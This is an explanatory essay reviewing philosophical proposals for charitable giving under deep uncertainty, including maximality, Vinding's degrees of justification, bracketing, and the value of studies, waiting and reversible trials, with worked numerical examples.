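The coin toss is better than the small project at every probability, although neither policy grant is. So a donor can still be justified in preferring one option to another. Thornley suggests finding actions that are never the best by comparing each action with slightly different versions on either side of it. If there is no plausible view on which a middling donation is better than both a smaller and a larger one, the donor should rule it out.

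One of the judges liked the argument but was reluctant to let it override other moral views. An action that is best under one probability estimate can be terrible under another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view of the evidence, but the employee should leave and campaign for a pause on another. The coin toss is also odd because, once it has landed on firmness, the donor is left with a grant worth between 3 and 8, which is no longer clearly better than the small project worth 4.

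Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, shared second place. He objects that under maximality, a single outlying probability can overturn the agreement of all the others. He would replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree. One formula he gives as an example takes the difference between the midpoints of two ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. Doing nothing has a midpoint and a width of zero, so the comparison with doing nothing looks like this:

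| Range of expected values | Verdict under maximality | Vinding's degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to +3 | Neither better nor worse | 0.2 |
| −0.1 to +4.9 | Neither better nor worse | 0.96 |
| +0.1 to +5.1 | Better | 1.04 |

It is hard to believe that the lower two rows differ as much as maximality implies. But the formula has its own difficulty, because adding the same background event to both actions can reverse the comparison between them. Suppose four probability distributions give A the values 1, −1, −1 and −1, and give B the values 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is higher. Now add an event that happens whatever we choose, with the values −1, −1, 1 and 1. A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, while B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1, so B's range is now higher. Vinding, who gives this example, isn't sure the reversal is a defect and doesn't insist on this formula.

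DiGiovanni worries more generally that the ends of the range are themselves too vague. If the campaign's lower end is −2 and its upper end could be anywhere from +1 to +4, the midpoint could be anywhere from −0.5 to +1. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will remain unclear but expects far fewer of them than under maximality. That seems likely for public health programmes, where trials put some limit on the range. For efforts to shape the distant future, the people who set the ends of the range would mostly be guessing.

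### Going by foreseeable effects

Many people's first response is to ignore the effects they can't foresee, but they need a principled way to decide what to ignore. A donor could count only the children whom mosquito nets save, or only a possible effect on the risk of extinction. DiGiovanni once objected that nothing seemed to favour one choice over the other.

He, Jesse Clifton and two colleagues have since developed a method called bracketing. Its bottom-up version starts from the people affected. For each person, we ask whether one action is better for them at every probability in the range. We set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear and add up the effects on the rest. If the nets clearly help some children and it is unclear whom else they help or harm, the nets are the better choice by this method. We don't have to assume that the unclear effects cancel out.

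It can also lead to strange results, as in this case from the original paper. The probability of some event could be anything from 0 to 1, and the numbers are the welfare of three people.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 either way |
| Action B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 either way |

A is better for Ann, the first person, whatever happens. Which option is better for the other two depends on the probability of the event, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and favours A, even though B is certain to produce more welfare. Clifton, DiGiovanni and their colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so it favours B.

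*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), the other second-placed essay, defends choosing A. Its author, who writes as Impartial Partially, argues that our reasons to do good come from individual people. Ann could complain if we chose B, while neither of the others has a settled complaint against A. But if the other two agreed beforehand to share whatever they got, each would have 5 under A and 10 under B, and both would complain about A. It seems odd that such an agreement should change which action does more good.

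One judge thought that the essay had strengthened the case for the bottom-up version but doubted that the best forms of bracketing would tell us what to do. Mosquito nets probably make things better for some people in the far future and worse for others, and we can't tell which effect is larger. Bracketing also helps only if the remaining effect is clear. Nets clearly prevent malaria, but we don't know how a workshop on nuclear weapons would affect the chance of war even in the near term, so setting aside the distant future doesn't help the donor decide.

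### Learning more, waiting and reversible steps

Finding out more looks like the safest response. In the first example, where the project had a 51% chance of helping, suppose the donor could pay for a study that is right 60% of the time about whether the project helps or harms. The donor funds the project if the study is favourable and otherwise gives the $1 million to the health charity. This saves about 980 lives in expectation, compared with 200 if the donor gives directly to the charity without the study, so the study is worth about 780 lives.

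But the donor has to know that the study is right more often than not. If its methods share a bias and it is right only 40% of the time, a donor who trusts it loses about 620 lives in expectation. Nobody can check how often such studies are right about extinction risk. Research can also backfire directly, as when al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons because of warnings about them.

A donor can instead save the money until the evidence improves. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $1.63 million in ten years. But if other donors have taken the best opportunities by then and each dollar does half as much good, the larger sum achieves about a fifth less than $1 million would have at the start. Some opportunities also disappear, such as the chance to support treaty talks before they end. Waiting is also useful only if the donor will know more by the end of it.

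Vinding favours building up knowledge and flexible resources, partly because they would let people act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replies that any particular way of doing so probably has large side effects, including on events that could fix the course of history, and that these could easily outweigh the intended benefit. Vinding doesn't see why large and uncertain side effects should rule out a comparison instead of just weakening it. But they can rule it out if their value is imprecise, meaning that it is represented by a range instead of a single number. If a sure benefit of 1 unit comes with side effects worth between −5 and +5, the total is between −4 and +6, which includes both net harm and net benefit.

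Reversible steps have a stronger case when their results are visible. Suppose the campaign with the range from −2 to +3 has its effect gradually over ten years, at 0.5 units of help or harm a year, and the first year reveals which it is. The donor can fund one year and carry on only if the campaign helps. The expected value is then

5p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

which is 1.15 at a probability of 30% and 3.9 at 80%. The range no longer includes zero, so the trial is better than doing nothing at every probability that the evidence allows. It would be better even if the campaign had only a 10% chance of helping.

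All of the improvement comes from being able to see the result and undo any harm. If the donor learns nothing from the first year, they have only paid for a year worth between −0.2 and +0.3. If a rival government responds to the first year by building missiles, stopping the campaign won't remove them. So before calling a step reversible, a donor should ask what they would observe if it were doing harm, and whether stopping would end the harm. Public campaigns that change how governments see each other will often fail this test, but pilot projects on crisis communications might pass, because users can report whether they received and understood the messages.

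### When the outcome may not be good

So far the outcome has been plainly good, and only the action's effect on it has been in doubt. People can also be wrong about whether an outcome is good. Making an outcome more likely achieves nothing if it is worthless and does harm if it is bad. For example, someone may help bring down a cruel government and find that a civil war follows.

Doubts about an action's effect and about the value of the outcome also combine. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a campaign makes an outcome more likely and, independently, a 60% chance that the outcome is good. The campaign does good if it makes a good outcome more likely or a bad outcome less likely, and the probability of this is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. The campaign is therefore only slightly more likely to do good than harm, even before the donor considers costs or whether the harms would be larger than the benefits.

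DiGiovanni thinks that we can't judge precisely either how an action changes the chance of different futures or how good those futures would be compared with each other. A long human future could contain far more suffering than the present, among animals as well as people, though most people assume it would be good. If the value of such a future could reasonably be anywhere from −1 to +2, even an action that is certain to make it more likely could have a positive or negative value.

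This doubt doesn't affect every reason to prevent a catastrophe. A nuclear war would kill people who are alive now and want to go on living, which is a reason to prevent it whatever the distant future would be like. But a donor who relies on this reason should compare preventing nuclear war with other ways of saving lives. On the nuclear experts' median estimates, spending $500 million on a crisis communications network would cost up to $40,000 per death averted, while the health charity in the first example saves a life for $5,000. The network would be as cost-effective as the charity only if the catastrophes it prevented would have killed 80 million people on average, eight times the minimum in the experts' definition.
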